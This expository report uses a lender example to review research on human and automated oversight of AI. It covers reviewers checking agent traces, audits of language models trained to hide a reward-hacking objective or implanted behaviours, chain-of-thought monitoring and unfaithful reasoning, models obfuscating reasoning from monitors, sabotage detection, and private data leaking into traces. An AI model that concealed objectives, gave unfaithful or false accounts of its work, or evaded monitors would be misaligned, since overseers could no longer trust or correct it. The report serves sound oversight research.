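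The third experiment changed the order. Its 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model, then saw its predictions and could revise. This let the researchers calculate the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance towards the model's figure that a person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ is the revised estimate and $m$ is the model's prediction. A person who starts at 900,000 dollars, sees a prediction of 1.5 million and moves to 1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight didn't differ significantly between the clear two-fact model and the opaque eight-fact one. The harm from seeing the formula also disappeared.

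Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. The numbers in the formula may have distracted people from the odd layout. Participants in the first two experiments also had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who knew the formula guessed high, which may have pulled their own price up. The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-fact model, dropped the guessing step. Half the participants also saw a red notice about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account.

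The table shows how seeing the formula affected people's corrections for the three-bathroom apartment. The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if seeing the formula had no effect.

| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
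| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates first | No significant difference (p = 0.847) |
| 4, without notice | 397 | No guessing of the model's answer | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with notice | 403 | Red notice about the layout | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

The harm appeared again without the guessing step, so the high guesses can't fully explain it. The notice made people correct more and almost eliminated the harm. For an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the remaining difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.101), though there may still have been a small one.

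The notice worked because the researchers knew which apartments were odd. They had read the formula, seen that it would overvalue bathrooms, and planned the odd layouts accordingly. Seeing the formula therefore helped people who were looking for the model's weak points, although it hindered those judging a single apartment. This gives the lender a reason to show the model's workings to whoever tests the system, and to be more cautious about showing them to loan officers.

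Participants earned a flat fee of between 1 and 2.50 dollars, and no one would lose a home because of a careless answer. A trained loan officer might do better. The experiments varied what people saw of the model but gave everyone the same information about the apartment, so they provide no evidence on whether reviewers would do better or worse without the bank statements.

### Checking an agent's steps

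A reasoning trace is much longer than a formula, and a reviewer has to find the mistake in it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that uses a web browser to do tasks. Magentic-UI displays its plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. Each of the three studies had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

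In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Excluding runs that timed out or broke down, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

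In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the basket, but the agent had added only two. The participant read the log and believed it. A record can be complete and readable but still false, and a reviewer who checks only the record won't find the error.

Participants found the display long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter ones, with the full trace still available. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written summary linked its claims to screenshots. A checklist set out what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist. Across all answers, right and wrong, their judgments were correct 57%, 63% and 77% of the time. The study tested each display on different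 tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier. Participants also took longest with the checklist, at nearly nine minutes a task compared with six and a half.

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This makes it risky to rely on reasoning traces, because a sensible plan can contain one badly executed step. A loan officer might approve of a trace that compares income with debts and then checks the lending rules, but miss that the model read the wrong month's income.

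For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to the supporting text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. They judged 73% of the answers correctly (35 of 48) with the old display and 77% (37 of 48) with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one.

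They did find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, although with so few people this could be chance. They were also more confident. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick. A lender that summarises traces for its reviewers could pass on the model's mistakes in the same way and make them easier to believe.

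Outside the laboratory, people with full access may not read much of what they can open. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers who used coding agents at work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked usually skimmed. Afterwards, many took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

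Some of these shortcuts are reasonable. A good automated test may find a fault that nobody would spot by reading, and the developers also did a lot of work beforehand to restrict what the agent could do and split tasks into small pieces. One of them read and approved every line of code for serious projects. But the interviews didn't measure how many errors anyone missed, and the developers were heavy users who mostly gave their agents small tasks. The study is good evidence that experts often don't read the traces they have access to, but it is weak evidence about how much harm this does.

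### What oversight rules expect of reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals and argues that their writers assume abilities people don't have. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human input. Under those 7, reviewers are expected to understand how the algorithm works, weigh all the relevant information themselves and override the algorithm when it is wrong.

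Reviewers may defer to a machine and check less for themselves, which is called automation bias. London police, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Reviewers may also make decisions worse by overriding the machine. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

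Green thinks that an oversight rule can do harm even when everyone follows it properly. An agency can buy a faulty system, assign someone to review its decisions and feel safe, then blame the reviewer when it goes wrong. He would require the agency to justify the system in writing, with evidence that its reviewers catch errors, and get public approval before using it. Under such a rule, a lender would have to find out which errors its loan officers catch in a forty-second review.

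Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept that the evidence is mixed but are more hopeful. In some studies operators did catch automated systems' mistakes, and researchers partly know what helps. They propose four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

- *Causal power*: she can change the system or its effects.
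- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can choose an action and carry it out, which is hard if she is exhausted or bored.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

Full access helps mainly with the second condition, and only if the loan officer has time to read. It doesn't help an officer who can't reverse a refusal, or whose manager rewards her for the number of cases she closes. Sterz and colleagues also list measures likely to help, such as practising on known errors, selecting which outputs a person reviews, and letting reviewers form a view before they see the machine's. They count time pressure as a hindrance, and warn that reviewers who must write a report after every override may stop overriding. Their list is a guide for designers, and they don't measure how much each item contributes.

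The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His stronger argument is that whoever relies on human review should have to show that it works. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A lender that relies on its reviewers to catch errors should therefore test whether they do.

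### Information that did help

Some kinds of extra information have improved people's decisions. In the apartment experiment, a red notice only two sentences long led people to make more corrections. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite work by Shang and colleagues in which counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the result, improved decisions people made with AI. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that people relied less on AI answers they shouldn't have trusted when those answers expressed doubt in words.

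All three additions were short, and each gave the reader something to act on in that case. A formula or a full trace leaves her to work out what is odd about the case. A loan officer might do better with the line "this score falls to 4% without the clinic payments" than with six pages of reasoning. That line resembles the explanation that the EU Court thought might satisfy an applicant in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but it still reveals the clinic payments to the officer. The notice "the score depends heavily on payments unrelated to debt" would reveal less and might be enough to make her review the case again.

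Warning reviewers about unusual cases requires identifying those cases first. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect them. That model will miss some, and reviewers who get used to the warnings may look less carefully at files without one.

### How many errors the lender's reviewers would catch

Suppose that 1,000 of the lender's 100,000 decisions each year are wrong. Apart from the forty-second confirmations, staff open one file in ten and read it properly, and they notice half the errors in the files they open. If they pick files at random, they catch

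$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 50$$

errors a year and miss 950. The guess of one half is close to the 13 out of 24 in the third agent study, but it is probably generous. Those participants knew that they were hunting for errors, and half the answers in front of them were wrong. Only one loan file in a hundred contains an error, and Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is more likely when a system is usually right.

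| Files opened | Share of errors noticed | Errors caught | Files read for each error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 50% | 50 | 200 |
| 20,000 at random | 50% | 100 | 200 |
| All 100,000 | 50% | 500 | 200 |
| 10,000 at random | 75% | 75 | 133 |
| 10,000 at random | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 chosen by a warning system, containing 400 of the errors | 50% | 200 | 50 |

When staff open more files, they catch more errors, but they also read proportionally more people's bank statements. Even if they opened every file, they would still miss half the errors. Reviewers who notice more of the errors in the files they open catch more without exposing anyone else's data, but even perfect reviewers who open one file in ten can't catch more than 100 errors. The warning system in the last row is hypothetical, and its benefit depends entirely on how well it picks out faulty files. If it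 works as assumed, ordinary reviewers using it catch twice as many errors as perfect reviewers who choose files at random.

Staff time limits the first option. At ten minutes a file, reading 10,000 files takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly one full-time job. If the lender has the same employee read 20,000 files at five minutes each, and the rush cuts the share of errors she notices from 50% to 25%, she still catches 50 errors. The lender has then exposed another 10,000 applicants' files without catching any more errors.

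Reviewers also reverse correct decisions. Among 10,000 files opened at random, about 9,900 contain a correct decision. If reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of those, they create 99 new errors while catching 50. To break even, they can wrongly overturn only about one correct decision in 200. In the third agent study, participants using the old display rejected 2 of the 24 correct answers. A loan officer would probably reverse decisions less freely than a volunteer answering yes or no. Sending doubtful cases to a second reviewer before changing them would reduce wrongful reversals, but it would also expose those files to another person.

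None of the experiments with apartments or agents measured how much reviewers' access to information reduced anyone's privacy. Data about apartments include no medical history, and a stranger's question about aquarium tickets reveals little. The lender could fill this gap with a fairly inexpensive experiment. It could plant known errors in the files of invented applicants, give some loan officers the full bank statements and others only a list of income and debts, and compare how many errors each group caught and how many correct decisions each group reversed. If the two groups did equally well, it would be hard to justify showing every loan officer the clinic payments.

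## Experiments with auditors and automated monitors

A loan officer with forty seconds for each case is a poor test of how much a full record can reveal. Specialist auditors have more time, better tools and permission to experiment on the model, and a monitoring program can read every file. To find out what either can catch, researchers plant a fault in a model or make it misbehave in a known way, then vary how much of the system the auditor or monitor can see. Because they know what is wrong with the model, they can count what was missed. A working lender can't do that because it doesn't know which of its 100,000 decisions were wrong.

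### Searching for a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up a game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They also trained it to conceal this objective, because a model that admitted it when asked would be easy to audit. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho attribute the outcome to access: a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send prompts and read the answers failed.

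This supports deeper access, but four teams is a very small sample, and the team that failed may have had less skill or luck. Weights and training data were also provided together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. An auditor who can search the training documents might find the source of a strange objective without looking at the weights. For a lender, the training data could be the more awkward part to hand over, because if it had trained its model on old loan files, it would have to show them to auditors.

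Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an investigator agent, a language model that questions another model on its own, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, slanting policy discussions towards Russia's interests, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback. The researchers used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the model not to disclose it.

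The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made sixteen attempts on each suspect with each set of tools. It could always chat with the suspect, and in most versions it had one more tool. With *text completion*, the suspect continues raw text outside the usual chat format. With *prefilling*, the investigator writes the first words of the suspect's answer. With *user sampling*, a method from the game by Marks and colleagues, the suspect writes the user's next message instead of its own. In versions with a helper, a second language model wrote and ran many varied prompts.

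| Tool added to chat | Looks inside the model? | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Reports from another auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal values towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

An attempt counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right. This criterion is generous, since an auditor who gave a lender ten theories would still have to find out which was true.

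The same three prompting methods were no better than plain chat without a helper. In two thirds of the attempts that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Tools for inspecting the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% with the suspects that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points with those that had the stronger training against disclosure.

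Extra information can hurt because somebody has to interpret it. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. It's also harder to think of the right theory than to check one. In one case, a tool that breaks the model's computed values into recognisable topics picked out programming-contest test formats. This was close to the truth, since the model cheated on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

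The contrast with the game by Marks and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because none of the investigator's tools gave it the suspects' training data, and a more capable agent or a human expert might make better use of a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Their own main results come from variants of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with deliberately implanted faults. Faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

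The three best tools required no access to the model's internals or to stored customer records, but the auditor had to be able to send the model raw text or write part of its answer. A lender whose provider offers only a chat interface could not give an auditor the most productive tool, even if it opened every applicant's file.

### Trading access against the number of files

Some audits depend on real cases, and in those audits the number of files used matters to the people whose data is in them. Goyal and colleagues measured how far more of one auditing resource could make up for less of another. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of the target model each could see, how many answers it received, and how large the auditing network was. Access ranged from the decision or reply alone to everything up to the *hidden layers*, the stages of computation between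 the input and the answer.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as applicants with and without clinic payments. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the typical error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the auditing network was reasonably large. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. The gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it better by collecting more of them.

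That means opening more people's files, unless the auditor uses invented ones, so it helps to know when to stop. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, weigh the evidence after every answer instead of fixing the sample size in advance. Let $L_t$ be the probability of the first $t$ answers under some assumed pair of approval rates, and $\delta$ the largest gap the rules allow. The auditor tracks

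$$\Lambda_t = \log \frac{\text{highest } L_t \text{ with a gap above } \delta}{\text{highest } L_t \text{ with a gap of } \delta \text{ or less}}$$

and stops when this number is high enough to report a breach or low enough to clear the system. Suppose again that the rules allow 2 percentage points and the auditor keeps finding approval rates of 70% and 75%. After 400 files in each group, the best explanation with a breach fits the answers about 1.6 times as well as the best one without. After 4,000 it fits about 90 times as well. An auditor who stops at 20 to 1 would need roughly 2,650 files from each group. If the rates were 70% and 80%, about 350 would do.

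The auditor therefore opens the most files when the lender is close to the limit. In experiments by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, such audits often ran out of queries before reaching a verdict. Seeing scores instead of decisions could greatly reduce the queries needed to compare approval rates, but it didn't reliably help when the comparison was restricted to people who deserved approval, at least near the limit.

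An auditor who compares only average scores can also miss a difference in approval rates. Suppose everyone in one group has a 5% estimated risk of default, while the other group is evenly split between 2% and 8%. Both groups average 5%, but a lender that rejects anyone above 6% would approve everyone in the first group and half of the second.

Goyal and colleagues scored their other two tasks by AUROC, the chance that the auditor finds a randomly chosen bad case more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect auditor gets 1.

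In one of these tasks, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. A lender could cheat a black-box audit this way by answering a sick applicant's application with the result for a healthy one. An auditor who saw only decisions scored about 0.50, no matter how many queries it made. Also seeing the raw score and the hidden layers raised the average to about 0.69. The models were small, with five inputs each, so 0.69 doesn't predict how well an auditor would do with a language model. But the decision-only audit failed for a general reason, which is that a yes or no contains almost no sign of which input produced it.

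The last task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. Most of the lies were false answers to true-or-false questions that the models otherwise answered correctly. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with access to only that first layer scored 0.92 after training on 100 transcripts, while one with no access to hidden layers scored 0.90 after training on 3,000.

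That exchange would appeal to an operator worried about exposure, because the lender might let an auditor read one layer of the model instead of thousands more conversations. It still exposes some data, since values computed from a bank statement carry information about the statement. The auditor also has to know what to look for. When the auditing networks were tested on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind they did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts usually made this slightly worse, perhaps because the networks had learned the quirks of one kind of lie.

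People also struggle to detect unfamiliar faults. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors with extensive records of research projects scored an AUROC of 0.59 at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones, which is not significantly better than chance.

### Reading the reasoning or watching the actions

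An automated monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a model's work and flags misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's newest flagship model, compares three monitors that receive different parts of the same work. One receives the inputs and the reasoning trace. Another receives the inputs, the outputs, and the model's software tool calls and their results, but not the trace. The full-context monitor receives all of these. OpenAI measures each monitor's recall, the share of misbehaviour that it flags.

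OpenAI concludes that many severe kinds of misbehaviour can be identified from the actions alone, without the reasoning. If an agent at the lender deleted a customer's file without permission, the log of its actions would show it. Subtler cases are harder, because a deliberate failure and an honest mistake can look identical from outside. The van owner's refusal is more like these cases, because either her debts or her clinic payments could equally explain a 7% score, and only the trace might indicate which.

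In *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025), when the model made no attempt to hide anything, monitors that read only its reasoning caught about 96% to 98% of malicious behaviour, while monitors that saw only its actions caught 8% to 20%. A lender is unlikely to see such a large difference for ordinary errors, such as reading the wrong month's income, because they involve no harmful plan that the model might write down in its reasoning.

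Reading a model's reasoning can even lead a monitor to reverse a correct verdict. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes cases in which a monitor recognised from the answer alone that a model had broken its rules, then cleared it after reading its reasoning. The people who checked the web-browsing agent made a similar mistake. A lender could guard against this by having its monitor judge the decision both before and after reading the trace, and keeping both verdicts.

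Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out what has to go right before reading a trace is worth the trouble:

1. The trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning.
2. A person can read it.
3. It matches the computation that the model actually performed.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour that the trace reveals.
5. The monitor does better with the trace than with the actions alone.

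They call the improvement in the last condition *uplift*. It is the most useful of these measures for an operator deciding whether to keep traces, because traces can repeat an applicant's private data. Suppose the lender plants 100 faults, and its monitor finds 60 using inputs and actions, but 75 when it also has the traces. The uplift is 15 faults. If it were only two, the lender would gain little by storing a second copy of everyone's clinic payments. Uplift could differ for other kinds of fault, so the lender would need to test the kinds it cares about.

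A customer can't assume that the uplift will survive the next model upgrade. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially less useful for monitoring than that of its earlier models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it found the reasoning still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman checked the public reports of these two companies and Anthropic and found that no company's reports covered all five conditions, although each condition appeared in at least one company's reports. The companies mostly rely on private tests, which outsiders can't repeat without seeing the raw traces.

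### Whether the trace reports what drove the answer

A trace is *faithful* if it reports what actually drove the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two other properties, a trace's legibility and its coverage, meaning whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models did well on both. But a legible trace with full coverage can still be unfaithful. It might argue from the van owner's income and debts to a refusal, with no step missing, even though the clinic payments had tipped the score.

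Researchers can't read a model's true reasons directly, so they plant one. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), the researchers put multiple-choice questions to two models and added hints that pointed to a particular answer. The hint might be a suggestion from the user or a detail in the question's metadata. If the hint changed the model's answer, it must have had some influence, and the trace ought to mention it. The measure is

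$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint changed}}$$

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a lender shouldn't take a long trace as a sign of candour. Further training that rewarded correct answers produced only modest improvements, which then levelled off. In another test, models rewarded for exploiting the hints learned to use them more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

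Those models are old by now, and two is a small sample. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models from nine families, with 498 questions and the same six types of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the model's answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models also acknowledged hints that came as a user's suggestion more often (53.9% of cases) than hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%).

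So some faithfulness is possible, but a lender can't rely on a single figure for it. The figures also depend on how traces are classified. Young had earlier applied three classification methods to the same cases and got rates that spanned almost 13 percentage points. A planted hint in a quiz is also much easier to recognise in a trace than the gradual effect of three months of bank payments.

In Young's experiment, a keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. A lender whose AI provider withholds raw reasoning, for example, would miss most of these acknowledgments if it stored only the model's stated reason for each refusal. A summary from the provider might preserve them, but the lender could not check.

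Models may also mention some influences more readily than others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern extends to lending, it could hurt the van owner. Clinic payments could well be a helpful hint, since illness may predict missed payments, and the model might therefore use them without mentioning them.

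Young credits Baker and colleagues with a reasonable reply to all this. A trace can be useful for monitoring without mirroring the whole computation, as long as its contents correlate with the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch. Difficult tasks may also force models to write out the relevant reasoning, because many can do only so much without doing so. Scoring a loan is perhaps too easy a task to require written reasoning.

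### Evidence of a fault and proof of a reason

A trace can be good evidence for one purpose and poor evidence for another. Suppose, for example, that the clinic payments decided 100 of 1,000 refusals. In the other 900, the model would have refused anyway, but nine of the traces still mention the payments as a reason. The chance that the payments decided a given refusal is 10% before anyone reads its trace. The table shows the chance afterwards, using the two rates from Anthropic's experiment and one near the top of Young's range.

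| Faithfulness rate | Chance if the trace mentions the payments | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 74% | 8% |
| 39% | 81% | 6% |
| 90% | 91% | 1% |

Even at the lowest rate, a trace that mentions the payments is strong evidence that something went wrong, and investigators of real incidents have used traces in this way. But at a rate of 25%, a trace that doesn't mention them lowers the chance that something went wrong only from 10% to 8%. A lender that searched its traces for the word "clinic" and found nothing would therefore have learned very little, and would be wrong to show those traces to a regulator as proof that health played no part.

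A mention of clinic payments doesn't prove that they decided the case either. If the model mentioned them in 25% of the affected cases but in 90 of the 900 unaffected ones instead of nine, a mention would mean only a 22% chance that they had decided the case. The lender can't learn which rate applies by reading more traces, because it doesn't know whether the traces give the real reasons.

The lender can check whether a detail in the trace affected the decision by rerunning the case, as the hint experiments do. If a trace mentions the old letter asking to postpone a payment, the lender can remove the letter, score the application again several times, and see whether the refusal stands. A lender that kept the trace but discarded the original inputs or the model version could no longer run this test. To test the clinic payments, the lender should replace them with ordinary purchases of the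 same size, so that monthly spending stays the same.

The trace is still useful for this purpose, because an application contains hundreds of details and the trace helps in choosing which to remove first. But when the van owner asks for the principles actually used in her case, the lender shouldn't copy the trace into its reply. If the trace lists the old letter as the reason, but the application is still refused with the letter removed, she could spend months disputing a letter that didn't affect her result.

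## Measurements of what traces and inferences reveal

A lender that keeps a model's reasoning traces also keeps the personal data in them, even after it deletes the applicant's bank statements. The model copies some of this data from the application. A trace may also contain conclusions that appear in no document, such as "probable long-term illness". Researchers have measured both kinds of exposure, almost always using data about invented people.

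### Private data in traces and answers

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open language models as personal assistants. They invented 20 people and gave each a profile of 26 facts, including age, address, medication, religion and favourite food. The model received a profile and a task, such as booking a restaurant table or a doctor's appointment, and then a request for one of the facts. A good assistant would tell the doctor's office the person's age but wouldn't tell the restaurant. Combining every profile, fact and task, of which there were eight, produced 4,160 prompts.

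Eight of the models wrote a reasoning trace before answering. The researchers told them to use placeholders in the trace, such as "<age>" instead of "41", but DeepSeek-R1 did so in only about 5% of its traces, and the others in about 1% or less. At least one real fact from the profile appeared in 19% of traces from one model, 78% from another, and between 49% and 55% from each of the other six.

In 5% to 32% of cases, the same models' answers revealed a fact they should have withheld. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 49% for traces and 5% for answers, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. A trace counted if it contained any fact from the profile, even one the model was right to share, whereas an answer counted only if sharing the fact was inappropriate.

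Green and colleagues also read 100 of the leaking traces and classed about three quarters of the leaks as simple recollection. When asked for a user's age, the model wrote that the user was 34 and then considered whether to share it. A loan model that has to compare income with debts would probably write both down in the same way.

To test the effect of longer reasoning, the researchers controlled the length of traces from three of the models. Whenever a model was about to finish early, software inserted a word such as "Wait" to keep it going. As the traces grew from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers that revealed a fact that was inappropriate to share fell by about 10 percentage points on average, while the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12 points.

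A longer trace has more room for private facts, which probably explains part of the rise. Green and colleagues suggest that the inserted words made the models reconsider their first decision and then share less of everything. The results fit this explanation, because two of the three models also became less willing to share facts that the task required. The models had become more cautious but no better at telling which facts to share. A model that reasons at length without the inserted words might not become more cautious.

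Private data in the trace sometimes reaches the answer. In about 6% of DeepSeek-R1's outputs, some of the reasoning appeared in the answer. In one case the model correctly refused to tell a restaurant the user's age, then began reasoning again in the answer and wrote that the user was 41.

Newer models have the same weakness with other people's records. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models invented records of three people, like those a hospital portal or an insurer's help desk might give a model. A rule allowed the models to disclose personal data only to the person it concerned. In the four model families that could reason before answering, between 3% and 49% of complete replies had protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant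 difference. A lender therefore can't rely on such an instruction to keep information about the van owner's mother out of the trace.

### Reasoning length and eleven types of data

Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, used types of data that software can check exactly. They sorted eleven types by how much harm a leak could do:

- mild: name, sex, job title and company name
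- medium: date of birth, phone number, email address, IP address and MAC address (a number that identifies a device on a network)
- high: credit card number and US social security number

Each prompt gave the model one invented item, then asked for it, either plainly or with an instruction to reason step by step. The researchers ran 100 tests of each kind for every type of data on six models. The item reappeared in 52% of the plain replies and 86% of the step-by-step ones. Llama 3.3 repeated the social security number in 4% of plain replies and in every step-by-step reply.

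These rates are high partly because the prompts asked for the data, so they don't show how often an ordinary loan trace would contain it. They also cover the trace and the answer together, so they can't confirm that longer reasoning makes answers reveal less.

A further experiment limited the number of reasoning tokens, using six of the data types. The table shows how often the item leaked.

| Model | No reasoning | 138 tokens | 345 tokens | 690 tokens | 1,035 tokens |
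|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 27% | 47% | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Mixtral | 73% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47% | 53% | 53% | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen3 | 46% | 93% | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| o3 | 2% | 0% | 14% | 49% | 57% |

For four of the models, most of the increase came as soon as they reasoned at all, so a lender using one of them would gain little by shortening its traces. OpenAI's o3 looks safer with a low limit, but Ahrend and colleagues attribute this to replies that broke off before the model had finished reasoning. A lender couldn't use such replies to decide a loan.

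### Filters and their mistakes

If models won't leave personal data out, the lender can try to catch it afterwards. Ahrend and colleagues compared four kinds of filter, each of which decided whether a reply contained personal data:

- Rules look for fixed patterns, such as an "@" for an email address or 12 to 19 digits for a credit card.
- A trained classifier learns which words and pairs of words tend to appear in replies that contain personal data. This one learned from 2,220 examples.
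- An entity recogniser is a model that finds names, companies, dates and similar items in text. The researchers used a small one called GLiNER2.
- A language model acts as judge, reading the reply and reporting whether it leaks anything. The researchers tried OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus.

The next table counts the leaks in 1,100 step-by-step replies from each of three models, and how many each filter missed.

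| | Mixtral | DeepSeek-R1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks before filtering | 1,094 | 847 | 701 |
| Left after rules | 614 | 565 | 468 |
| Left after trained classifier | 551 | 675 | 326 |
| Left after entity recogniser | 68 | 19 | 34 |
| Left after o4-mini as judge | 599 | 565 | 282 |
| Left after Claude Opus as judge | 0 | 331 | 74 |

(The detailed results for o4-mini start from 800 DeepSeek-R1 leaks instead of 847, so that figure is slightly too favourable.)

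On these counts, the entity recogniser looks like the best choice for a lender that doesn't know which model it will use next, though some of its success came from false alarms. Only one of DeepSeek-R1's 100 replies about credit cards contained the card number, but the recogniser's published score implies that it flagged nearly all of them, which would leave almost nothing to read.

Ahrend and colleagues ranked the filters by a score that penalises both misses and false alarms and gives the most weight to card and social security numbers. Claude Opus ranked first on three of the six models, the recogniser on two, and the simple rules on DeepSeek-R1. The published summary gives the recogniser an average recall of only 0.56, but the detailed counts imply at least 0.90 for every model, so the counts are probably more reliable.

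No filter was best in every case because each missed different kinds of data. The rules caught every leaked email address but no names, job titles or companies, which have no fixed pattern. Claude Opus caught every name in DeepSeek-R1's replies but none of the 50 leaked social security numbers, 13 of which the rules caught.

Combining filters can help. Nearly all the leaks in the table that the recogniser missed were IP and MAC addresses, and the rules caught every MAC address. Using both would have left at most 33 leaks from Mixtral, none from DeepSeek-R1 and 13 from o3, but it would also have produced the false alarms of both.

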